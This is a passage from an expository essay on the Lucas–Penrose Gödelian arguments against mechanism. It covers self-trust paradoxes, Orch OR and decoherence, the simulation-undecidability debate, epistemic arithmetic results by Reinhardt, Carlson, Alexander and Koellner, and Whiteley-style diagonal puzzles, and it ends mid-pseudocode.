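3. Let F′ be F with "I am F" added as an axiom. If I am F, the new axiom is true, and adding a true axiom to a sound system gives a sound system. So F′ is sound as well.
4. By Gödel's theorem, if I am F, then the Gödel sentence of F′, written G(F′), is true and F′ cannot prove it.
5. I have now established the statement "if I am F, then G(F′) is true". If I am F, then F proves everything that I can establish, so F proves this statement.
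6. F′ contains all of F and also the axiom "I am F". So F′ proves G(F′), which contradicts step 4. Therefore I am not F.

The reasoning doesn't depend on which system F is, so it would apply to every formal system and refute mechanism.

A mechanist could reply to Lucas that M itself might assert "if I am M, then M's Gödel sentence is true" without contradiction. Penrose answers this reply by adding "I am F" to F as an axiom. The resulting system, F′, can then derive G(F′), its own Gödel sentence rather than F's, from the conditional statement.

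Chalmers reads the argument as showing at most that I cannot know that I am F. Even that would be striking, because it would mean that scientists could never discover which formal system captures human reasoning. Penrose answered that the argument starts from the supposition "I am F", whether or not anyone knows it, and so supports the stronger conclusion that I am not F.

### Whether a reasoner can be certain of its own soundness

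Step 2 assumes that people can be certain their methods of proof are sound. Chalmers came to think this assumption is the argument's mistake, largely through discussions with Daryl McCullough, another reviewer. Chalmers supports this view with a proof that certainty about one's own consistency leads to a contradiction even if one is not a formal system.

The proof adapts a result of the logician Martin Löb. It assumes a reasoner who can do ordinary arithmetic and draw simple inferences, and who, on becoming certain of a statement, can also become certain of being certain of it. The reasoner must know these facts about itself too. Arithmetic then allows the construction of a sentence N that is equivalent to "I am not certain of N". The reasoner can argue:

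1. Suppose I were certain of N. I would then be certain that I am certain of N. Since N is equivalent to its opposite, I would also be certain that I am not. So I would be inconsistent.
2. I am certain that I am consistent. So I am not certain of N.
3. That is what N amounts to, so N is true.

The reasoner has now become certain of N, and by the first step it is inconsistent.

The contradiction arises even if the reasoner's thoughts don't follow an algorithm. A person whose brain contained a halting oracle would run into it too. Chalmers infers that Penrose is wrong to take the contradiction in his second argument as a refutation of mechanism. In his view, we should instead reject the assumption that we can be certain of our own soundness, though we may still be sound.

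McCullough (1995), in *Can Humans Escape Gödel?*, illustrates the problem with an experiment. A person has to answer questions truthfully by pressing a "yes" or a "no" button, and the experimenter asks, "Will you push the 'no' button?" Pressing either button gives a wrong answer. An honest person will therefore press neither and can privately know that the correct answer is "no".

Now suppose that probes read the person's beliefs directly and flash a "yes" or a "no" light, and that the question is whether the "no" light will flash. If the person comes to believe that it won't, it flashes and the belief is false. A person who reasons "my beliefs are always right, so the 'no' light will not flash" is wrong to trust that premise, and McCullough points out that thinking harder doesn't help.

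The answer to this question depends on what the person believes about it, and mathematicians rarely face such questions. Penrose therefore replied that a reasoner can safely trust itself if it asserts only that particular programs never halt, which is all the halting argument needs.

His example is a reasoner, B, that asserts exactly the true statements of this kind. B may also think privately about other matters, including the fact that everything it asserts is true. No contradiction follows, because the sentence "B does not assert this sentence" is not equivalent to a statement that a program never halts, so B never has to assert it.

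B, which Penrose describes as an oracle system, can trust itself only because it isn't a program. If B were a program, "B never asserts this sentence" would be a statement that a certain search never halts, and the contradiction would return for a B that knew its own program and trusted itself. The example shows that a non-computable reasoner could have a kind of self-trust that a program with full knowledge of itself could not, but it doesn't show that people resemble B. B can settle every question about whether a program runs forever, whereas people have settled only some. A program that doesn't know which program it is may also be able to trust itself.

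Restricting the argument in this way also breaks step 3. F′ proves a statement S exactly when F proves "if I am F, then S". Even if S is only the claim that some program never halts, the longer statement is not, because "I am F" is a claim about everything that people could ever prove. If I trust F only when it proves that programs never halt, I have no reason to trust its theorems of this longer form, so I can't conclude that F′ is sound, even about halting. In *Penrose's New Argument and Paradox*, Stern makes the same objection to restricting the argument to arithmetic.

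Without a restriction, the argument's principles contradict one another. Stewart Shapiro concluded in 2003 that the argument seems to need this unrestricted form. He found that the usual ways of restricting it either make Penrose's reasoning invalid or rely on assumptions that a mechanist can reject. Koellner tested the argument in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II* (2018), using a formal system designed to handle such self-application safely. Per Lindström, who had also judged the argument inconclusive in 2001, later remarked that it was less clear exactly why it fails.

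Feferman disagreed with Penrose's argument, although he found a computational model of the mind extremely implausible. He said the Gödelian argument did nothing to strengthen his view. His review corrects several mistakes in the book's logic. For example, Penrose wrote that a consistent system always stays consistent when one adds its Gödel sentence as an axiom, which is false for some unsound systems. Penrose accepted the corrections, and Feferman did not think the mistakes by themselves undermined Penrose's case.

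Feferman based his own view on how mathematicians work. They use insight, inspiration and earlier experience rather than searching through all possible proofs in order, and no general rule guarantees success. This is a good reason to think that mathematicians do not work like a simple theorem-prover, but it does not show that they reach results no program could.

Penrose answered the objection that real mathematicians make mistakes by saying that their errors are correctable, and that he was describing what mathematical understanding can achieve in principle. He warned that if mathematical reasoning were fundamentally unsound, science would collapse with it. But mathematicians can have excellent reasons to trust their methods without the kind of certainty that Chalmers's proof rules out. McCullough admits that he is more relaxed about the possibility that his own reasoning is unsound, and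 the second argument gives someone with that attitude no reason to reject mechanism.

### From uncomputable thought to uncomputable physics

If Penrose is right about thought, no computer could completely simulate a mathematician's brain, even in principle, and some part of physics would have to explain why. Ordinary quantum mechanics does not seem to provide that explanation, because an ordinary computer can simulate a quantum computer, although it may take vastly longer.

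Randomness does not help either. Claude Shannon and three colleagues proved in 1956 that if a machine that tosses fair coins has some chance of listing exactly a particular set of answers, an ordinary machine can list that set too. The reason, roughly, is that an ordinary machine can work through all possible runs of coin tosses and keep the answers that enough runs produce.

Penrose therefore looks for the missing process in a part of quantum theory that many physicists also find unsatisfactory. Between measurements, a quantum system changes smoothly according to Schrödinger's equation and may be in a superposition, a combination of several states such as being in two places at once. A measurement yields one of those states, with probabilities that the theory predicts. The theory does not define which physical events count as measurements. Penrose believes that Schrödinger's equation and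 the measurement rule are not really consistent and that a better theory will replace both.

His proposal, objective reduction, is that large enough superpositions come to an end by themselves. In Einstein's general relativity, an object's mass bends space and time around it. An object in two places at once would therefore involve two different shapes of space-time, and Penrose thinks that such a combination is unstable. Its lifetime is approximately

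t = ħ / E

where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π, and E is the energy it would take to pull two copies of the object apart, from the same place to the two places in the superposition, against their mutual gravity.

This formula implies that a proton in two well-separated places would stay in both for more than ten million years. A water droplet with a radius of a thousandth of a millimetre would settle into one place in about a tenth of a second, and one ten times wider in about a millionth of a second. Objective reduction would therefore have almost no effect on individual particles, but would keep anything visible to the naked eye in one place.

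### Orchestrated objective reduction

Penrose had no detailed idea where this would happen in the brain until Stuart Hameroff, an anaesthesiologist, read *The Emperor's New Mind* and suggested microtubules. These hollow tubes help cells keep their shape and move materials around. They are made of tubulin, a protein that can change shape slightly. Penrose and Hameroff named their combined theory orchestrated objective reduction, or Orch OR.

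In this theory, many tubulin molecules enter a superposition of different shapes together. The superposition grows until the masses involved reach the threshold for objective reduction, which leaves only one pattern of shapes. That pattern affects how strongly nerve cells influence one another. Penrose expected a single event to extend over thousands of nerve cells, and he thought the selection of the pattern was uncomputable. The timing could follow a simple formula like the one above.

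The theory does not yet contain a rule for that choice. Penrose says that the physics he needs "has yet to be discovered" and that his reasons for expecting it to be uncomputable are far from conclusive. The physicist Lajos Diósi proposed a very similar kind of gravitational collapse in 1989, but in his version the outcomes are purely random, which would not explain the ability Penrose attributes to mathematicians. So the experiments could confirm that gravity ends superpositions without supporting Penrose's claim about thought.

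The theory also faces biological objections. Stanley Klein, another of the nine commentators, asked how a delicate quantum state could survive within microtubules and extend across the gaps between nerve cells, and Penrose agreed that this was a fundamental problem. Rick Grush and Patricia Churchland attacked the logic and the biology in *Gaps in Penrose's Toilings*. Penrose and Hameroff replied that some of Grush and Churchland's important claims were factually wrong. Penrose defended the logic and physics, and Hameroff defended the biology.

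Orch OR is also a theory of consciousness. Chalmers doubts that it explains consciousness any better than computation does, since it is just as puzzling why quantum events in microtubules should produce experience. His objection concerns the feeling of understanding and leaves open whether such events could help people answer halting questions.

### Tegmark's estimate and the experiments

The physicist Max Tegmark calculated in 2000 how long a quantum superposition could last in the brain. Decoherence destroys a superposition when its surroundings, such as nearby ions and water molecules, interact differently with each of its states. He estimated that this would take about 10⁻¹³ seconds in microtubules and as little as 10⁻²⁰ seconds in firing nerve cells. The brain processes in question take between a thousandth and a tenth of a second, so even in the most favourable case the superposition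 would last only a ten-billionth of the time needed.

Hameroff, Scott Hagan and Jack Tuszyński replied in 2002 that Tegmark had analysed a model of his own, with states 24 nanometres apart, whereas Orch OR involves much smaller separations. Their corrected decoherence time was at least ten million times longer than his, but still far short of the 25 milliseconds that Orch OR uses for a typical conscious event. To close the gap, they suggested that a cell might protect the superposition. Layers of ions and ordered water might shield the microtubules, the cell's energy supply might help keep the water ordered, and the arrangement of the tubulin might correct errors.

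Experiments have since weakened the objection that living things are too warm and wet for quantum effects. In 2007 Gregory Engel and colleagues reported signs of wavelike energy transfer in the light-gathering proteins of bacteria, and in 2010 a related group found such signs at the temperatures of living cells. The 2010 signs lasted only about 300 femtoseconds, nearly a hundred billion times shorter than 25 milliseconds. Later work attributed much of the signal to vibrations of the molecules.

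In 2024 Nathan Babcock and colleagues reported that large networks of the amino acid tryptophan, including those in microtubules, emit ultraviolet light cooperatively, a quantum effect that persisted at room temperature. In the same year, Sana Khan and colleagues found that rats given a drug that stabilises microtubules took about a minute longer to lose consciousness under an anaesthetic gas. This result suggests that microtubules may be involved in anaesthesia, but the drug could act through their ordinary functions, such as transport within nerve cells.

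Physicists have also tested gravitational collapse itself. In Diósi's version, collapse gives charged particles tiny random pushes, which should make matter emit faint radiation. Sandro Donadi and colleagues looked for this radiation with a germanium detector beneath the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy and reported in 2021 that there was too little for the simplest form of the model to be right. Penrose's proposal does not include these pushes, so this result does not rule it out, but it makes fewer testable predictions.

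None of these experiments bears on whether the outcome of a collapse is computable. Even if a superposition in a microtubule lasted the full 25 milliseconds, that would show only that the brain uses quantum mechanics, as a quantum computer does.

### Whether undecidability rules out a simulated universe

*Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything* (2025), by Mir Faizal, Lawrence Krauss and colleagues, applies the argument about mathematical understanding to the universe as a whole. It treats a future theory of quantum gravity as a formal system. By Gödel's theorem and related results, some true statements in that system's language cannot be proved within it. The paper concludes that no algorithm can generate all physical truths, that grasping the rest requires a "non-algorithmic understanding", and that the universe therefore cannot be a computer simulation.

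In *Provability vs. Execution*, a comment on the paper, Redden (2025) replies that this confuses what a system can prove with what a process can carry out. Redden's example is Conway's Game of Life, which is played on a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. At every step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell becomes alive if exactly three are. The rules are simple, but people have built patterns in the game that work as general-purpose computers, so no algorithm can tell, for every starting pattern, whether the grid will ever settle down.

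A computer can still run the game, because working out the next step requires only the present state of the grid, not knowledge of whether the pattern will eventually settle. Likewise, a computer can search for an odd perfect number while nobody knows whether the search will end. Incompleteness limits what observers can predict about a universe with computable laws, but it does not stop a computer from running those laws. A simulation would be impossible only if getting from one state of nature to the next required settling an undecidable question, and Redden finds no evidence that it does.

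Redden's reply refutes the inference from unprovable statements to a universe that can't be simulated. If people had a non-algorithmic understanding, a computer could not simulate a universe that contains them. But Lucas and Penrose were trying to establish that people have such an understanding, and Gödel's theorem alone doesn't prove it. Redden goes a little too far, though, in saying the Church–Turing thesis shows that no physical device could hypercompute, since the thesis is only about what a person can compute by following rules.

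### What would count as evidence

No finite list of results can prove that a process is uncomputable, since a computer could reproduce the list from a table of stored answers. Penrose agrees that nobody could observe uncomputability directly, but says the same is true of determinism, the idea that the present state of the world fixes its future. Physicists could still show mathematically that Newton's theory is deterministic, test the theory in other ways, and conclude that the world is deterministic wherever the theory holds. Likewise, a well-tested theory whose equations imply uncomputable behaviour would be evidence that nature behaves uncomputably.

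The uncomputable part of such a theory would also have to matter at the precision that real objects have. Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards proved in 1981 that the ordinary wave equation can turn a computable state into an uncomputable one. But their starting wave has infinitely many, ever finer ripples, and no instrument could prepare or measure it. A brain that used an effect like this to answer halting questions would need unlimited precision despite heat and noise.

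Support for Orch OR would require a law that determines which pattern each collapse produces, and experiments that distinguish the law's predictions from random choice. So far, the outcomes of quantum measurements agree with the probabilities in the standard theory. If collapses in microtubules were also random in this way, the theorem of Shannon and his colleagues would apply, and the collapses could not supply the ability that Penrose attributes to mathematicians. No experiment has yet shown hypercomputation, in the brain or anywhere else.

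The law would also have to be further from computable than Penrose's first argument suggests. He accepts that the same reasoning applies to machines with a halting oracle, to machines with stronger oracles, and so on through every level that an algorithm can describe, so the missing theory would have to go beyond all of these. McCullough argues that this is a problem for Penrose, because a science of the brain would describe mathematically which statements a person finds certain. Whether or not that description is computable, it would allow the construction of a Gödel sentence for people, so a person certain of being sound would still fall into contradiction. If people cannot give up that certainty, the argument counts against every mathematical theory of the mind, including the one Penrose hopes physicists will find.

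## Formal models of a mind that knows things

Lucas and Penrose made arguments about what a person "can see to be true", but neither gave a full set of rules for that phrase, and Lucas said no one could completely formalise it. This makes their arguments hard to check, and Penrose's second argument turned out to rely on principles that contradict one another. Logicians have therefore written down axioms for an ideal knower and worked out what follows from them. If mechanism contradicts the axioms, this can be proved. If it doesn't, a logician can often show this by describing a machine that satisfies them all.

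### Gödel's disjunction

In his Gibbs lecture to the American Mathematical Society on 26 December 1951, Gödel drew a more cautious conclusion from his theorems than Lucas later did. He argued that at least one of two things must be true. Either the human mind, even within pure mathematics, "infinitely surpasses the powers of any finite machine", or some problems about whole numbers are absolutely undecidable, meaning that no proof a human mind could conceive would ever settle them. According to *The Ethics of Logic*, the text of the lecture survives in manuscript and appeared in print only in 1995.

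Absolute undecidability is much stronger than having no proof in some particular system. Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, but Gödel pointed out that a stronger system, with axioms about sets of numbers, can prove Peano arithmetic consistent. That system cannot prove its own consistency, but a system that adds axioms about sets of sets of numbers can prove it, and so on.

*On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I* (Koellner 2018) sets out the argument for the disjunction, using K for the set of statements that the idealised human mind can prove and assuming that they are all true. Suppose some formal system F proves exactly the statements in K. Then F is sound, so by Gödel's first theorem there is a truth of arithmetic, S, that F does not prove. So S is not in K, and neither is its negation, which is false. No human proof could settle S, which makes it absolutely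 undecidable. If there are no absolutely undecidable statements, then no formal system proves exactly the statements in K.

If a machine M listed exactly the statements in K, we could write a program P that runs M and halts if M ever lists "P never halts". Whether P halts would then be an absolutely undecidable problem.

Gödel called the disjunction a "mathematically established fact" and said both halves might be true. He was convinced that the mind surpasses every machine and that there are no absolutely undecidable problems, but he did not think he could prove either claim. He accepted that a machine might produce everything people can prove. If so, he said, people could never know with mathematical certainty that all its results were correct, and they would mistake this inability to understand themselves for a sign that their minds had no limits.

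Gödel also thought that each half of the disjunction counted against materialism. If the mind surpasses every machine, its workings can't reduce to those of the brain, which looks like a finite machine. If there are absolutely undecidable problems, mathematics is not merely a human creation, because a creator knows everything about what it creates. The last premise is doubtful, since someone who writes a program that searches for an odd perfect number may have no idea whether it halts. Gödel could have replied that the programmer is ignorant of a fact about numbers, which nobody created, but that assumes what he was trying to prove.

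### Benacerraf: a machine that cannot tell which one it is

Lucas concluded outright that the mind surpasses every machine. Benacerraf (2003), in *God, the Devil, and Gödel*, a paper first published in 1967, tried to reconstruct the best argument for this conclusion and then asked what it really established. In outline, the reconstruction is this:

1. Whatever I can prove is true, so the statements I can prove, together with everything that follows from them by logic, are consistent. I have just proved this.
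2. Any part of a consistent set is consistent, and I can prove that too.
3. Suppose there is a machine M, described by its program, about which three things hold. I can prove that M's output includes basic arithmetic. I can prove that everything M lists follows from statements I can prove. And M lists everything that I can prove.
4. I can then prove that M is consistent, and can put this in the form of the arithmetical sentence Con(M).
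5. So M lists Con(M). By Gödel's second theorem M is inconsistent, and since everything it lists follows from what I can prove, so am I. This contradicts step 1.

We must give up at least one assumption in step 3. Lucas rejects the assumption that M lists everything he can prove. Benacerraf saw that it is equally consistent to keep this assumption and say that Lucas cannot prove the other two claims about M. He wrote that "if I am a Turing machine, then perhaps I cannot ascertain which one", and that such a machine cannot obey Socrates' instruction to know thyself.

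It matters that step 3 describes M by its program, because a person who sees only M's output would not know which program to write a consistency statement for. The conclusion also applies to knowledge of other machines. If I were given a second machine with the same program as mine, and I could read the program, I still couldn't prove both that it does basic arithmetic and that everything it lists follows from what I can prove.

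Lucas replied to Benacerraf in 1968. He thought "you are a machine, but you cannot know which" meant no more than "you are yourself", which nobody need worry about. In *Satan stultified*, in the version reprinted as Lucas (2003), he also argued that the position was incoherent. Benacerraf's mechanist holds that I am some machine, but for each particular machine there is an argument that I am not that one. Logicians call a set of claims with this pattern omega-inconsistent.

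This kind of mechanism still has content, because it implies that a program like P runs forever and that no human proof will ever show this. Lucas's argument works only against machines for which a person can establish the conditions in step 3. If it worked against each machine in turn, the charge of omega-inconsistency would be serious. Lucas assumed that he could check those conditions for any machine a mechanist named, and would know if they held. This amounts to assuming that he could recognise any sound machine as sound, however long its program.

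Benacerraf himself found a worse problem, which he described in an appendix. His principles about proof lead to a contradiction even without any assumption about machines. The contradiction comes from a sentence that amounts to "I cannot prove this sentence", and the reasoning is much the same as Chalmers later used against Penrose. Benacerraf hoped that some repaired version of the principles would still support his conclusion, and left the repair for another paper.

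### Arithmetic with an operator for knowledge

Most logicians adopted a repair that concerns the grammar of the word "know". If "knowable" is a predicate, it applies to the code numbers of sentences, just as "even" applies to numbers. One can then construct a sentence in arithmetic that refers to its own code number and denies that it is knowable. Stern cites results by John Myhill in 1960 and Richard Montague in 1963 showing that such a predicate leads to contradiction if everything knowable is true and everything proved is knowable.

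An operator, by contrast, attaches to a whole sentence and makes a longer one, as "not" does. If K is an operator that means "one can know that" and S is a sentence, then K S is also a sentence. But no sentence can contain itself, so the paradoxical sentence can't be built.

In the 1980s Stewart Shapiro and William Reinhardt developed systems of epistemic arithmetic, which consist of Peano arithmetic together with this operator. The axioms for K are:

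- Logic: K S, whenever S is a truth of logic.
- Inference: if K(if S then R) and K S, then K R.
- Truth: if K S, then S.
- Awareness: if K S, then K K S.

The ideal knower also knows the axioms. Epistemic arithmetic puts a K in front of each axiom of Peano arithmetic and each of the four above. It therefore contains K(if K S, then S) for every S, which means the knower can know that what it knows is true. This is the formal counterpart of the certainty about one's own soundness that Penrose needed.

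These axioms imply that nobody could ever identify an absolutely undecidable halting question. Suppose someone knew that no proof will ever settle whether a program Q halts. If Q halted, its finite run would prove that it does, so this person could conclude that Q never halts. That conclusion would settle the question, which contradicts the supposition. If it is absolutely undecidable whether a search for an odd perfect number halts, mathematicians will never answer the question or know that it is undecidable.

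### Three versions of mechanism

Benacerraf's suggestion is easier to state with K. We number the Turing machines and write M(e) for the set of statements that machine number e lists. Reinhardt distinguished three claims a mechanist might make, which differ in whether and where K appears.

| Claim | In symbols | Together with the axioms |
|---|---|---|
| Some machine lists exactly what one can know | for some e, K = M(e) | consistent (Reinhardt) |
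| One can know that some machine does | K(for some e, K = M(e)) | consistent (Carlson) |
| There is a machine of which one can know that it does | for some e, K(K = M(e)) | contradictory (Reinhardt) |

The order of the words matters here. The owner of a stolen bicycle can know that somebody took it even if there is nobody they know to be the thief.

Alexander (2011), in *A Dichotomy in Machine Knowledge*, gives a short proof that the last claim contradicts the axioms. Suppose I can know, of a particular machine M, that it lists exactly what I can know. I can then write the program P for this M, and the proof, put in terms of P, runs as follows:

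1. P halts if and only if M lists "P never halts". Since M lists exactly what I can know, P halts if and only if I can know that it never halts.
2. Suppose P halts. Then I can know that it never halts, and whatever I can know is true, so it never halts. This is a contradiction. So P never halts.
3. Steps 1 and 2 used arithmetic, logic, the assumption about M and the truth axiom. I can know all of these, so by the inference axiom I can know that P never halts.
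4. By step 1, P halts, which contradicts step 2.

Lucas, Penrose and Gödel all had this reasoning in mind, and it is correct as a proof about the ideal knower. It also extends beyond ordinary machines. Reinhardt proved that if one can know that some method yields only truths, one can also know a truth that the method misses. His theorem applies to any method that the language of epistemic arithmetic can describe, including a machine with a halting oracle. So an ideal knower that was such a machine could not work out which one it was.

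Step 3 is the only place where the proof uses K(if K S, then S), the knower's certainty that it is never wrong. Alexander showed that the contradiction disappears without this certainty. Here a machine "knows" a statement if it lists that statement. A machine that lists exactly the theorems of Peano arithmetic therefore knows only those theorems, and although they are all true, it does not know that everything it lists is true.

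*A machine that knows its own code* (Alexander 2013) constructs a machine that does know which machine it is. The machine's program can contain its own number, by the same trick that lets a Gödel program refer to itself. The machine lists everything that follows from arithmetic, the axioms for K other than the truth axiom, and the statement that K is exactly what the machine with this number lists. That statement is true, and so is everything else on the list. The machine can get through step 1 of the proof but not step 2, because the truth axiom, "whatever I can know is true", is missing from its list. P runs forever, but the machine never lists that fact.

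Alexander's doctoral dissertation extended this to infinite families of machines. In one family, each machine knows the program of every machine, including its own, and knows that the machines earlier in a certain order are never wrong. This resembles the tower of reflection, where each level assumes that those below it are reliable. The order, like the notations for ordinals, must have no infinite descending sequence. If it has one, no such family exists, provided that the machines also know some basic facts about ordinals.

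The claim in the middle of the table was harder to settle. Reinhardt conjectured that an ideal knower could be certain that it is never wrong and also know that it is some machine. Timothy Carlson proved this in 2000 using a detailed analysis of the arithmetic of ordinals. *The Rule of Global Necessitation* (2012) attributes the difficulty to the knower's certainty about its own truthfulness, which Carlson had to preserve throughout. In Carlson's model, the knower can know, for instance, that some machine lists exactly the programs that the knower can know to run forever, but it can never know which machine does so.

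These results also answer Lucas's charge against Benacerraf. Alexander's 2011 paper contains a machine that is certain of its own truthfulness and satisfies his version of the axioms, with K applied to ordinary whole-number arithmetic. So for a particular e, K = M(e) is true, and no correct argument from the axioms can show that it is false. Lucas was therefore wrong to think that each machine in turn could be refuted.

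### What Koellner proved

Gödel's disjunction refers to truths that nobody can know, so a formal version needs a way to say that a sentence is true. Koellner uses a system called EAT, which adds the standard axioms for truth to epistemic arithmetic and restricts those axioms to sentences that do not mention truth. Reinhardt had shown that the disjunction is provable from these axioms. Koellner thinks this vindicates, at least in some sense, Gödel's claim that the disjunction is an established fact.

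EAT cannot prove the half that Lucas wanted, because its axioms are consistent with the existence of a machine matching K. Koellner thinks EAT covers every assumption that Lucas and the early Penrose stated, so anyone who still wants to refute mechanism by this route needs a new assumption.

Lucas usually also assumed that a person can tell whether a given system is consistent. Koellner illustrates how strong this assumption is with the system that adds the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, to Peano arithmetic. The system is consistent if and only if the hypothesis is true, and in 2018 nobody knew whether it was. Anyone who could tell whether each system is consistent could settle every halting question, so, as Koellner points out, an argument against mechanism that starts from this ability assumes its conclusion.

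Penrose's second argument does not fit into EAT. Its key supposition, "I am F", covers everything a person can know, including facts about truth and knowledge, so the argument must apply the notions of truth and knowledge to sentences that contain those notions. Gödel had hoped for progress on such self-applied notions. According to Wang, he thought that if someone could resolve their paradoxes, "one would get a clear proof that mind is not machine".

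Several theories of self-applied truth now exist. Koellner chose one by Feferman, which separates determinate sentences, those that are definitely true or false, from the rest. Every sentence of arithmetic is determinate, but "this sentence is false" is not. He added knowability and called the result DTK. DTK allows one to infer from a sentence that it is true only if the sentence is determinate. Likewise, a proof of a sentence makes it knowable only if one can also prove that it is determinate. These limits prevent the contradiction that Myhill and Montague found, so K can be a predicate again.

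Penrose's argument breaks DTK's limits twice. First, he adds "I am F" to the system F as a true axiom, which requires inferring from "I am F" that this sentence is true. Second, he shows that if he is F, a certain Gödel sentence is true, and then counts this conditional among the things he knows. Koellner found that the sentences involved in both steps are indeterminate, so the argument is invalid in DTK.

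The disjunction has two versions, one about every sentence in the language of DTK and one about only the sentences of arithmetic. Corradini and Galvan (2024) explain in *A Note on Gödel's First Disjunct Formalised in DTK System* that DTK proves both, but only the arithmetical version is determinate, and so only that one counts as knowable and true. DTK also proves that no formal system matches K on all sentences, but this claim is indeterminate too, so the proof doesn't justify calling it true.

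Koellner proved that DTK can neither prove nor refute either half of the arithmetical version. Adding stronger principles about knowability does not change this, and he gives reasons to think that other plausible theories of truth would not either. A theory nobody has thought of may still fulfil Gödel's hope, but a consistent treatment of the paradoxes was not enough by itself.

Corradini and Galvan try to salvage part of Penrose's argument. In their earlier paper, *Analysis of Penrose's Second Argument Formalised in DTK System*, they read "I am F" as saying only that F proves exactly the arithmetical sentences that I can know. This makes the sentence determinate and both disputed steps legitimate, though they concede that the argument remains partly inconclusive. From this they derive that if a formal system matches K on arithmetic, one can know some determinate sentence outside pure arithmetic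 that the system cannot prove. They conclude that no formal system equals the mind in every respect.

Even if this is right, it gives people no advantage on the halting problem. "This program never halts" is a sentence of arithmetic, so a machine that matched a person on arithmetic would give the same answer as that person to every halting question. The sentence the machine missed would be about something else, such as truth or knowledge.

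Corradini and Galvan also claim that if a formal system proves an arithmetical sentence that one cannot know, then one cannot know that the system is consistent. This is wrong as stated. Their proof assumes that every consistent system is sound, and a counterexample is Peano arithmetic with the added false axiom that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. Nobody can know that axiom, yet anyone who accepts Peano arithmetic can prove that the enlarged system is consistent.

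### The ideal knower and real people

No person satisfies the axioms for K. The logic axiom implies that the knower can know every truth of logic, but Koellner points out that most of these contain more symbols than the observable universe has particles. The truth axiom implies that the knower is never wrong, but people make mistakes, as Frege did about his own axioms.

Koellner grants these powers on purpose, because they make mechanism easier to refute. If the axioms allow even this knower to be a machine, then weaker and more realistic assumptions taken from the same list cannot refute mechanism either, since removing axioms never creates a contradiction. So the theorems of Reinhardt and Carlson that mechanism is consistent with the axioms are still relevant to arguments about real people. They show only that these premises leave open whether anybody is a machine.

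Reinhardt's theorem that one cannot know which machine one is doesn't carry over in the same way, because it depends on the strongest axioms, in particular on the knower's certainty that it is never wrong. Benacerraf mentions someone who concluded from his paper that psychology as we know it is impossible, because either people are not machines or there are things they can never find out about themselves. That would follow only for people who were certain of their own infallibility. For anyone less certain, the theorem doesn't rule out a scientist one day writing a program that gives all their verdicts about which programs loop.

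In a review of a 2016 collection of papers on Gödel's disjunction, Panu Raatikainen reports that Shapiro, Timothy Williamson and Koellner all doubt that the ideal knower is a clear idea. Shapiro doubts that any notion of idealised human knowability is sharp and stable enough to support an argument like Lucas's. Williamson argues that once we start extending human powers there is no principled place to stop, and that every mathematical truth is provable in principle. If so, there are no absolutely undecidable problems, and by Gödel's disjunction this idealised mind surpasses every machine. That would not show that actual human minds do. Koellner also suggests that, on some interpretations, each half of the disjunction may itself be absolutely undecidable.

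According to a Mathematical Association of America review of the same book, Koellner's main difficulty is with idealising the mind when we lack a good model of it. Turing could idealise a clerk by allowing unlimited paper and time while leaving the work as it was, one small step after another according to a rule. With mathematical insight, it is much less clear what to hold fixed. Suppose the ideal knower starts from Peano arithmetic and climbs the tower of reflection. A machine can match it if we let it recognise only those ordinal notations that some program could list, but not if we let it recognise every correct notation. Either choice settles the question of mechanism in advance, and the axioms for K do not determine which one describes an idealised human being.

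## Puzzles built to defeat a particular reasoner

Lucas's method was to produce a sentence that a given machine could not assert. Whiteley's two-page reply, *Minds, Machines and Godel*, turned the method against Lucas with a sentence that needs no mathematics:

"Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence."

Whiteley's sentence says that Lucas cannot consistently assert it. If Lucas asserts it, he undermines his own assertion, because he is claiming that he can't make it without contradicting himself. So it seems that he can't consistently assert the sentence. Since that is what the sentence claims, it is true. Anyone else, including Whiteley, can assert it without contradiction.

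"Consistently" is vague when it describes a person, but the simpler sentence "Lucas will never assert this sentence" works just as well. It is false if he ever asserts it and true if he never does. So if Lucas asserts only truths, he will never assert this one, however clever he is.

Other people can be sure that the simpler sentence is true only if they can rely on Lucas never to assert a falsehood. He could assert it in a lecture, and then everyone who had called it true would be wrong. Knowing that F's Gödel sentence is true likewise depends on F's being consistent.

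Lucas's 1990 retrospect contains a possible reply to Whiteley. Lucas allowed that people can dismiss the ancient paradox "this statement is untrue", because nobody knows which statement it refers to until somebody has made it, and nobody can make it without knowing which statement it refers to. He credited Gödel with avoiding this objection. But Whiteley can avoid it too, by writing "Lucas will never assert the sentence on the blackboard in Room 3" on the blackboard in that room. The sentence is there before anyone asserts it, and the room number identifies it.

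According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hofstadter made an argument similar to Whiteley's in 1981, claiming that people would not even believe such a sentence. Martin and Engleman defended Lucas against Hofstadter in *The Mind's I Has Two Eyes* (1990).

Whiteley's sentence shows that people, like machines, can be unable to assert something that others can assert. It doesn't show that Lucas is a machine. Lucas could answer that he only ever claimed a difference between mind and machine, and that the sentence does reveal a difference between him and Whiteley. But nobody would conclude from this that their minds work on different principles. A stronger reply is that Whiteley's sentence is about Lucas, whereas a machine's Gödel sentence is about numbers. To test people in the same way as machines, one needs a halting question that a particular person gets wrong.

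### A program that does the opposite of what Alice answers

Here is an attempt at such a question, for a person called Alice:

```
print "Alice, will this program ever stop?"
wait for Alice to type an answer
if she types "yes": loop forever
if she types "no": stop
```

Either answer Alice types is wrong. If she types nothing, the program waits forever, so "no" would have been correct, but typing it would make it false. McCullough's two-button experiment put people in the same position.

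But the halting problem is about a program together with its input, and the input here is whatever Alice types. With the input "yes" the program never stops, and with the input "no" it does. Alice can answer both halting questions as easily as anyone. She just can't type a correct answer into the program, because whatever she types makes it do the opposite. She can still tell a friend, "It will never stop, because I'm not going to answer", and she will be right if she keeps her word.

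Lucas once toyed with a version of his argument based on Turing's theorem instead of Gödel's, involving a black box with the mathematician John von Neumann inside. He joked that the box could solve any problem in about the time the train takes from New York to Chicago. Suppose the program D uses this box in place of the decider H. D sends von Neumann its own text and does the opposite of what he replies. No reply he sends D can be right, but he can send "halts" and then correctly tell a visitor that D is looping.

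H cannot escape this way. It is a fixed procedure and D contains a copy of it, so H gives the same answer inside D as it does when run separately. A person's answers don't have to match like this. Alice can refuse to answer, change her mind after watching what the program does, or be wrong. Turing's proof refutes the claim that H always answers and is always right, and hardly anyone would make that claim about Alice.

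For the proof to apply to her fully, the program must contain a complete simulation of her:

```
simulate Alice reading this program and thinking about it
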